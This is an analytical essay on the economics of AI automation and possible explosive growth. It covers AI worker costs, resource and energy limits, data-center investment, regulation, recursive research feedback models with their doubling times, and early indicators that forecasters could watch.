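AI workers could become profitable even if their price never fell, because the people they replace become more expensive. The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to machines that can do every job in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), and Trammell and Korinek express it as a condition. Firms start replacing people once

capital per worker > (price of a machine worker) × α/(1−α)

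where α is capital's exponent in production. The left side rises as the economy grows. The right side stays the same as long as a machine worker takes the same amount of output to build. However high the price is, capital per worker eventually passes the threshold, provided that such a machine is possible at all.

By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has about $390,000 of capital per worker, and α is 0.3. A machine that could do a whole job would therefore be worth buying for up to about $900,000 if it lasted as long as ordinary capital. If it wore out after five years, the limit would be closer to $350,000.

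But a machine can be worth buying long before it is cheap enough to speed up growth. At $900,000 per AI worker, an economy that invested a fifth of its output would grow by only about 1.7 percent a year without technological progress. Rising wages are also slow to make an expensive machine profitable. If capital per worker grows by 2 percent a year, a machine that costs ten times too much today becomes profitable in 116 years. Hanson's argument therefore gives strong reason to expect full automation eventually, but fast growth in this century depends on machines getting cheaper. In Hanson's calculation, as Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, about 40 percent a year at the time.

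### Land and energy

AI workers and machines take up space and use energy and raw materials, which investment cannot increase as easily. Let κ be the accumulable share, the combined exponent in production on all inputs that investment can increase. In Trammell and Korinek's model, output in the long run grows at

g_A / (1 − κ)

where g_A is the growth rate of technology. Suppose g_A is 1 percent. Better technology raises output by 1 percent, and the economy invests part of the gain, so its capital also grows by 1 percent. That raises output by another κ percent, which pays for more capital, and so on. If only a third of inputs accumulate, which is roughly the case today, the successive gains are 1, 0.33 and 0.11 percent, and they add up to 1.5 percent a year. If AI workers replace people and natural resources keep a share of 5 percent, κ is 0.95. The successive gains then hardly shrink, and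 they add up to 20 percent a year.

The economy might take a very long time to reach 20 percent growth. If capital, including AI workers, grew by 5 percent a year at first, the same model implies that its growth rate would take 110 years to reach 10 percent. If AI workers were cheap enough for capital to grow by 30 percent a year from the start, growth would instead slow gradually toward 20 percent. So the cost of AI workers and the saving rate would determine growth for several generations, even though neither appears in the formula for long-run growth.

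The formula also takes g_A as given, but g_A depends on the growth model. With a constant number of human researchers, g_A stays at 1 percent in a second-generation model. In a semi-endogenous model with β at 3.1, it halves within 32 years, and so does the growth rate the economy is approaching. If AI also does the research, growth is explosive whenever λ/β + κ is above 1. With a return to research of one third, resources could prevent this only if their share were above a third.

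These results depend on resources keeping a constant share of income however scarce they become, which requires σ between resources and everything else to be 1. If σ is lower, the resource share rises as machines multiply. If resources start with 5 percent of income, unlimited machines and AI workers could raise output at most 20-fold with a σ of 0.5, and only 3.6-fold with a σ of 0.3.

After that, output could grow only as fast as research found ways to get more from each acre and each unit of energy. Trammell and Korinek show that growth would eventually slow if the return to research were below 1, even with AI doing all the work in production and research. The dispute about β would therefore matter again in a fully automated economy.

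Resource scarcity might not matter for a while, because growth would keep accelerating until the resource share had risen from 5 percent to about a third (again with a return to research of one third). If σ were 0.5 and nobody learned to use resources more efficiently, this would happen when output was almost seven times its present level. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would reach that level in just over seven years. That leaves little time to find substitutes, and estimates of how easily other inputs replace energy are well below 1 over short periods, though they rise over longer ones. Scarcity could therefore restrain very fast growth more than the 5 percent share suggests.

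The physical limits are distant. Trammell and Korinek calculate that human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even if output needed land and energy in fixed proportions, they see room for it to grow about a hundredfold. Growth of 30 percent a year would take almost 18 years to use up that room.

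Building power stations quickly enough is a more immediate problem. In data centers like the one in New Carlisle, 165 million AI workers, about as many as the American labor force, would draw roughly 330 gigawatts, or about two thirds of what American power stations now generate on average. If each AI worker replaced almost five people by working nights, matching the labor force's capacity would take only about 70 gigawatts.

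Erdil and Besiroglu think scarce resources are unlikely to prevent growth of 30 percent a year, by which they mean a probability of 10 to 33 percent. They base this partly on history. Growth became about 30 times faster after farming began, until slow population growth stopped the acceleration. That is only one bottleneck, which is very little to base a probability on. Their evidence from China is more useful. China's economy has grown by about 10 percent a year for long periods and by 15 percent in its best years, so 30 percent would require capital to expand about twice as fast as in the best year on record.

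### What firms have accumulated so far

AI chips are accumulating much faster than any of these models require. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold and sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant. The number of AI agents the world's chips can run has grown even faster, 4.6-fold in one year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026).

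Better chips account for part of the 2.5-fold growth, since a dollar buys about 49 percent more computing power each year. Spending must have grown by about 70 percent a year to account for the rest. It cannot keep growing that fast for long. American spending on data centers and their equipment is already about 2.5 percent of GDP. If it grew by 70 percent a year while the economy grew by 5 percent, it would reach 20 percent of GDP, more than all private investment today, in a little over four years. After that, spending could grow only as fast as output unless people saved more. Companies are already nearing the limits of their own funds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that five of the largest technology companies would soon invest more than their operations bring in.

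The surge in data centers has had a small effect on American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that the surge had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending had risen 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The rise in share prices that accompanied the surge brought the total effect to about 0.6 percent.

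Furman's estimate is weak evidence on whether AI workers can drive growth, because it counts only the spending on data centers and leaves out what they produce. The share of imports also matters only for a single country, since the world as a whole cannot import chips. Furman's investment figures are more informative. Other private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, so Americans paid for the data centers partly by investing less in other things. Data centers and their equipment now take about 13 percent of private investment, compared with the 70 percent that goes into AI workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

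There is little sign yet of the extra output that a large new workforce would produce. Furman calls the evidence of higher productivity debatable, and Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. A shortage of AI copies would not explain the missing output for much longer. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* cites an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a leading model at once, and the upper figure exceeds the American labor force. Firms can already multiply AI systems by investing, but these systems cannot yet do whole jobs, which the forecasts require them to do. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees.

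### Regulation

Governments could slow the growth of the AI workforce in several ways. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss limits on large training runs, bans on unsupervised AI in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, and copyright rules that keep AI companies from using data. They think it unlikely, again meaning a probability of 10 to 33 percent, that such measures will prevent growth of 30 percent a year. Restrictions would have to hold for decades in nearly all large economies, even though every government would be tempted to abandon them for the money and military power AI could bring. Training a capable system also gets cheaper and easier to hide as software improves.

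Their main historical example is England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. This is good evidence that a country cannot keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about whether rules can limit its use at home, because England was trying to hold back its rivals, not its own factories.

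American controls on selling AI chips to China have leaked in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates in its overview of AI chips that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. But a large AI workforce would be much harder to hide than a training run. Growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model comes from running hundreds of millions of AI workers, which requires data centers and power lines that any government can find. Local resistance to these is growing in the United States, where Collyns (2026), in *Data Centers*, describes heated opposition to the surge in construction.

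Rules that reserve some jobs for people would limit how far output could rise, but the limit might be high. If the law reserved a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were one third, output could still rise eightfold once machines did everything else in abundance. Growth would average about 30 percent a year if that rise took eight years, and about 5 percent if it took forty. A government could therefore keep growth well below 30 percent by slowing automation, without permanently banning anything. If taxes, permits and grid connection fees doubled the price of an AI worker, growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model would also fall, from 30 percent a year to about 18 percent.

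## How fast the acceleration would be, and when the forecasts would part

Economists who agree that full automation would make growth accelerate can still disagree by decades about the timing. The example here is again the fully automated economy, with output equal to A K and capital (including AI workers) growing by 20 percent a year at first, but AI now does all the research too. Technology improves by 1 percent a year at first, and research effort grows in line with capital, with λ = 1. The table shows output growth for two values of β, and for a second-generation model in which research has reached its maximum speed, so technology keeps improving by 1 percent a year.

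| Growth of output | β = 0 | β = 3.1 | Research at its maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| After 5 years | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| After 10 years | 38% | 30% | 23% |
| After 15 years | 261% | 41% | 24% |
| Output becomes infinite | after 16 years | after 27 years | never |

After five years the growth rates are still within 3 percentage points of one another, a gap that an ordinary recession could hide. Ten years later they differ widely. The initial growth rate of capital matters at least as much as β. If AI workers were so expensive that capital grew by only 5 percent a year at first, output would become infinite after 40 years with β = 0 and after 85 years with β = 3.1.

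### Ord's test

Growth can accelerate without output becoming infinite in a finite time. In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. In double-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last, but output remains finite at every date. In explosive growth, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

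To tell these apart, Ord writes the feedback as dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the speed at which technology (or AI capability) improves once it has reached the level A. A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) years, and the whole climb from today's level A₀ to infinity takes

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is explosive if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A^(1+ε), starting from A₀ = 1, the integral equals 1/ε, which is finite for any positive ε, however small. For f(A) = A log A, the integral grows like log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so growth is double-exponential rather than explosive.

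When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the idea production function makes f(A) proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so ε is λ − β. Economists who use this function find that growth explodes whenever it accelerates, but Ord points out that they get this result by assuming f(A) is a power of A. f(A) could plausibly be proportional to A log A instead, for example if the number of AI researchers were proportional to A and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. The right-hand column of the table is another example of this form, because the growth rate of capital there rises by one percentage point each time capital multiplies by 2.7.

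Hardly anyone in this debate expects a real quantity to become infinite. The date when a model reaches infinity is the point by which its equations must have failed, and they can fail long before then. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two coauthors fitted an explosive curve to two thousand years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. It described the past well, but population growth began to slow within a decade of its publication.

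### How quickly the doublings shrink

If f(A) is A^(1+ε), each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. With ε = 0.32 that is 80 percent. The doubling times then form a geometric series, and all of them together last

(first doubling time) / (1 − 2^(−ε))

which is about five times the first doubling. With ε = 0.05, each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the last, and infinity lies about 29 first doublings away. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. For A log A, it also assumes that A starts at 2.

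| Length of the doubling | Exponential | A log A | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 7 months | 11.6 months | 9.6 months |
| 5th | 12 months | 3.2 months | 10.4 months | 4.9 months |
| 10th | 12 months | 1.7 months | 8.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 20th | 12 months | 25 days | 6.2 months | 5 days |
| Infinity | never | never | after 29 years | after 5 years |

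The two explosive cases differ by 24 years. The A log A case never reaches infinity, but it completes a thousand doublings in its first ten years, while the explosive case with ε = 0.05 completes twelve. So for planning over the next few decades, how quickly the doubling time shrinks matters more than whether growth is technically explosive.

The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas whether growth explodes depended on their ratio. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference, ε, is therefore 0.39, and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If software efficiency doubles in 4.5 months at first, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

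Like the other estimates of λ above 1, 1.40 is implausibly high. Keeping the same return to research, 1.39, but lowering λ makes the acceleration slower:

| λ | β | ε | Progress ten times as fast | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.39 | after 17 months | after 19 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | after 23 months | after 26 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | after 44 months | after 49 months |

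Even a perfect estimate of the return would therefore leave the timing uncertain by a factor of two or three.

In each row, and for any ε, progress is only twice as fast as at the start when half of the time to infinity has passed, and ten times as fast when 90 percent has passed. With ε = 0.05 and the same first doubling of 4.5 months, infinity is 11 years away, and progress takes five and a half years to become twice as fast.

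Values of ε just above zero also make it meaningless to average forecasts of the date, though a median still makes sense. The time to infinity is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Li and colleagues show that for someone who thinks ε could be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, the average waiting time is infinite, even though an explosion is certain for every value in that range.

### The length of one turn of the loop

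These calculations treat the feedback as continuous, as if every improvement in AI instantly sped up research. In practice, people or AI systems first have to design, train, test and deploy the next system. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

Growth cannot be explosive if the generation time is fixed or has a minimum above zero, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. For example, f(A) = A² is strongly explosive in continuous time but produces only double-exponential growth when the gains arrive at fixed intervals. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generations shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, the same researchers running on the faster computers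 need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Computers then become infinitely fast after four years.

Some feedback loops could become very short. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. Continuous equations, such as those behind the six-year simulation of Davidson and colleagues, leave out the minimum time each loop takes, so they are least reliable just before the point where they predict infinite growth.

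A fixed delay still allows very fast acceleration. Li and colleagues prove that if the return to research is above 1, the growth rate eventually multiplies by that return over each delay. With a return of 1.39 and a delay of six months, progress becomes ten times as fast every three and a half years. With a delay of three months, the same tenfold speedup takes 21 months, not much longer than the 17 months Chan and colleagues calculate without a delay.

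Ord expects growth to be exponential while people do the research, then to accelerate as AI takes over and the loop gets shorter. Once the loop can hardly get any shorter, growth may settle into a much faster exponential until AI approaches some limit on its abilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a similar leveling off for the whole economy, where output growth rises toward 20 to 30 percent a year, the long-run pace at which computing power has accumulated.

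Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also makes the development cycle a limit. Burtsev borrows an idea from epidemiology, the number of new infections that each infection causes. The corresponding number for AI research is

(boost to research from a better AI system × share of that boost that survives into the next system) / (how much harder research has become)

If the strength of the feedback is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if it is below 1, the gains shrink. At a strength of 1.5, a gain can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle. More chips or researchers bring growth closer to that maximum but cannot raise it. Growing faster than that requires stronger feedback or a shorter cycle.

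Burtsev simulates five cases with a half-year cycle. The case without feedback takes 24 years to reach broadly human-level AI, a figure Burtsev chose to match expert surveys.

| Feedback | Human-level AI | Far more capable AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 years | 96 years | 72 years |
| Always below 1 | 21 years | 74 years | 53 years |
| Slightly above 1 for a time | 13 years | 25 years | 12 years |
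| Well above 1 for a time | 8 years | 11 years | 2.7 years |
| Far above 1 for a time | 4.5 years | 5 years | 5 months |

Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, and Burtsev picked the values to illustrate different outcomes. In these examples, even feedback that never reaches the threshold brings the more capable AI forward by 22 years. The forecasts differ far more about what happens after human-level AI than about when it arrives, so its arrival on schedule would be little help in predicting what comes next.

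The number always falls back below 1 eventually, because Burtsev assumes that research on any approach to AI becomes extremely hard as it nears that approach's limit. A new approach could start another burst. METR (2026) lists other reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### GATE and the timing of investment

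How soon growth accelerates also depends on how much people invest before AI can do most jobs. *GATE* (2025), an Epoch AI paper by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues, models this decision. In the model, a planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, chips, ordinary capital, and research on hardware and software. Training AI on more computing power lets it do more tasks, and running it on more computing power adds digital workers.

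Building quickly is expensive in the model. A chip factory takes about two years to build, chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, and the cost of new computing power rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion. The planner still invests enormous sums years before AI produces much, because people now earn about $50 trillion a year doing the work AI would automate, and automating it sooner is therefore very valuable.

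Erdil and colleagues model hardware and software research with semi-endogenous equations but hold all other technology fixed. Growth therefore comes from accumulating digital workers, and the dispute about β in the wider economy does not affect it. They fixed other technology partly because, if AI improved it, output would often become infinite at a finite date, and the planner could not compare plans that all yield unlimited consumption.

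Under the default settings of the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth exceeds 20 percent a year by the time AI can do 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent, the paper's threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These growth rates depend on how quickly the share of automated tasks is rising as well as on the share itself. With the model's default σ of about 0.6, unlimited digital workers on 30 percent of tasks could raise the economy's total labor input about 2.5-fold, even after people had moved to the other tasks, so growth would fade if automation stopped there.

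The dates are much less credible. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output, and the economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, a rate Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They then make three changes: much of the benefit of research goes to people other than the investor, workers cannot switch tasks, and investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks. With these changes, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still passes 30 percent around full automation.

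When the model includes the changes to research and investors' beliefs but still lets workers switch tasks freely, initial investment falls only to 15 percent of world output. Actual spending is far lower, with the United States spending about 2.5 percent of its GDP on data centers in 2026. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the difference. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, or that investors may see obstacles the model leaves out. Everything else in GATE depends on investment, so an error this large makes its dates unusable. Epoch AI warns users not to treat the numbers as its forecasts and considers the general pattern more reliable.

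### Early signs in economic data

Several economists have looked for signs of an approaching acceleration in ordinary statistics. One of them, William Nordhaus, concluded that growth of 20 percent a year was at least a century away, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Extrapolating past trends is a reasonable way to find out whether an acceleration has begun, but it cannot show what will happen once AI can do tasks that no earlier machine could.

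Interest rates should react earlier, because people who expect to be much richer soon will lend only at a higher rate. Under the earlier assumptions about saving (η at 2 and impatience at 2 percent a year), expected consumption growth of 20 percent a year implies an interest rate of 42 percent. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used this reasoning when the 30-year rate was 1.6 percent after inflation, and took the low rate as evidence against AI that could do nearly all work within 20 years. The low rate does suggest that few investors expected such AI to make them rich, but investors can be wrong. A modest rise in rates could equally come from government borrowing or from the data center boom itself. Interest rates also can't help estimate β, because the term of a 30-year bond includes both the explosion after 16 years and the one after 27.

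Labor's share of income is not a reliable guide to whether growth is about to accelerate. If machines did everything, the share would fall to almost nothing, but it could stay high until shortly before that. In the example from Aghion and colleagues, firms automate forever while workers keep about two thirds of income. The share can also fall without any acceleration. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) cites research in which capital's share in advanced economies rose by about 5.5 percentage points between 1980 and 2014, though growth did not explode in that period. It also cites an estimate that AI has lowered labor's share by 0.09 to 0.31 points from 52 percent, which is too little to support any of the forecasts.

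Economists also cannot rule out explosive growth by showing that machines are currently poor substitutes for workers. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth can become explosive even if machines and workers complement each other at any given moment, because more data and capital keep extending the range of tasks machines can do.

The pace of task automation is more useful, because it would show whether the time it takes to halve the remaining human tasks is shrinking fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of tasks in American private business in 2023. If firms automate 1.7 percent of the remainder each year, as in the past, people will do 17.4 percent after five years. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent, they will do 15.5 percent. Careful surveys might detect a difference of 2 points, but ChatGPT's estimates are too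 rough to do so. Even perfect surveys could not show whether machines will ever do the last few percent, which is why Jones and Tonetti's paths stay together for 75 years. The uncertain investors in GATE have the same problem, because the possible paths of automation are identical until one levels off.

*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) proposes a test based on the quality of new capital. In this account, electrification, computers and the internet made capital cheaper without making it more capable per dollar. If AI changes that, the change should show up in annual American data within one lifetime of capital, about 13 years. The test could work if acceleration is slow, but in the fully automated economy with β = 0, growth would already have passed 70 percent a year by then.

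### Early signs in AI research

AI research should show an acceleration sooner than the economy does. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a rolling test of whether a 1 percent rise in capability goes with a rise of more than 1 percent in the speed of improvement. A ratio above 1 would mean that the growth rate is rising, but it would not show that growth is explosive. If capability is A and the speed of improvement is proportional to A^1.05, the ratio is always 1.05 and capability reaches infinity in finite time. If the speed is proportional to A log A, the ratio is 1 + 1/log A, which is also 1.05 when A is about 500 million, yet capability never reaches infinity. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited range can settle the question without an assumption about how the feedback behaves beyond that range.

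The choice of scale can also create or hide an acceleration. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, would become infinite even if AI only became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test. Burtsev adds that a steep benchmark curve may come from more chips, and that a process that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress.

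Counts of activity are no better. OpenAI reported that its research agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in August 2026, but Li and colleagues point out that this figure does not measure how much useful research the agents did.

Even an observer with perfect records would need time to tell accelerating research from steady research. Li and colleagues give a formula for the number of improvements required. If each improvement raises A by 10 percent and the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error, the number is about 29 when ε is 0.39 and about 113 when ε is 0.05. At the starting pace that Chan and colleagues assume, 29 improvements would take about one year and 113 about four and a half years. When ε is 0.39, the observer could be confident only after most of the time to infinity had passed.

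Ord suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report their generation times, meaning the time between starting work on one system and using it to build the next. Laboratories do not yet publish this figure, but they can measure it without deciding how to measure intelligence. If it fell from six months to three, and then to six weeks, forecasters would know that one of the main limits on acceleration was weakening. If it stayed near six months, they could rule out the steepest curves for as long as that lasted.
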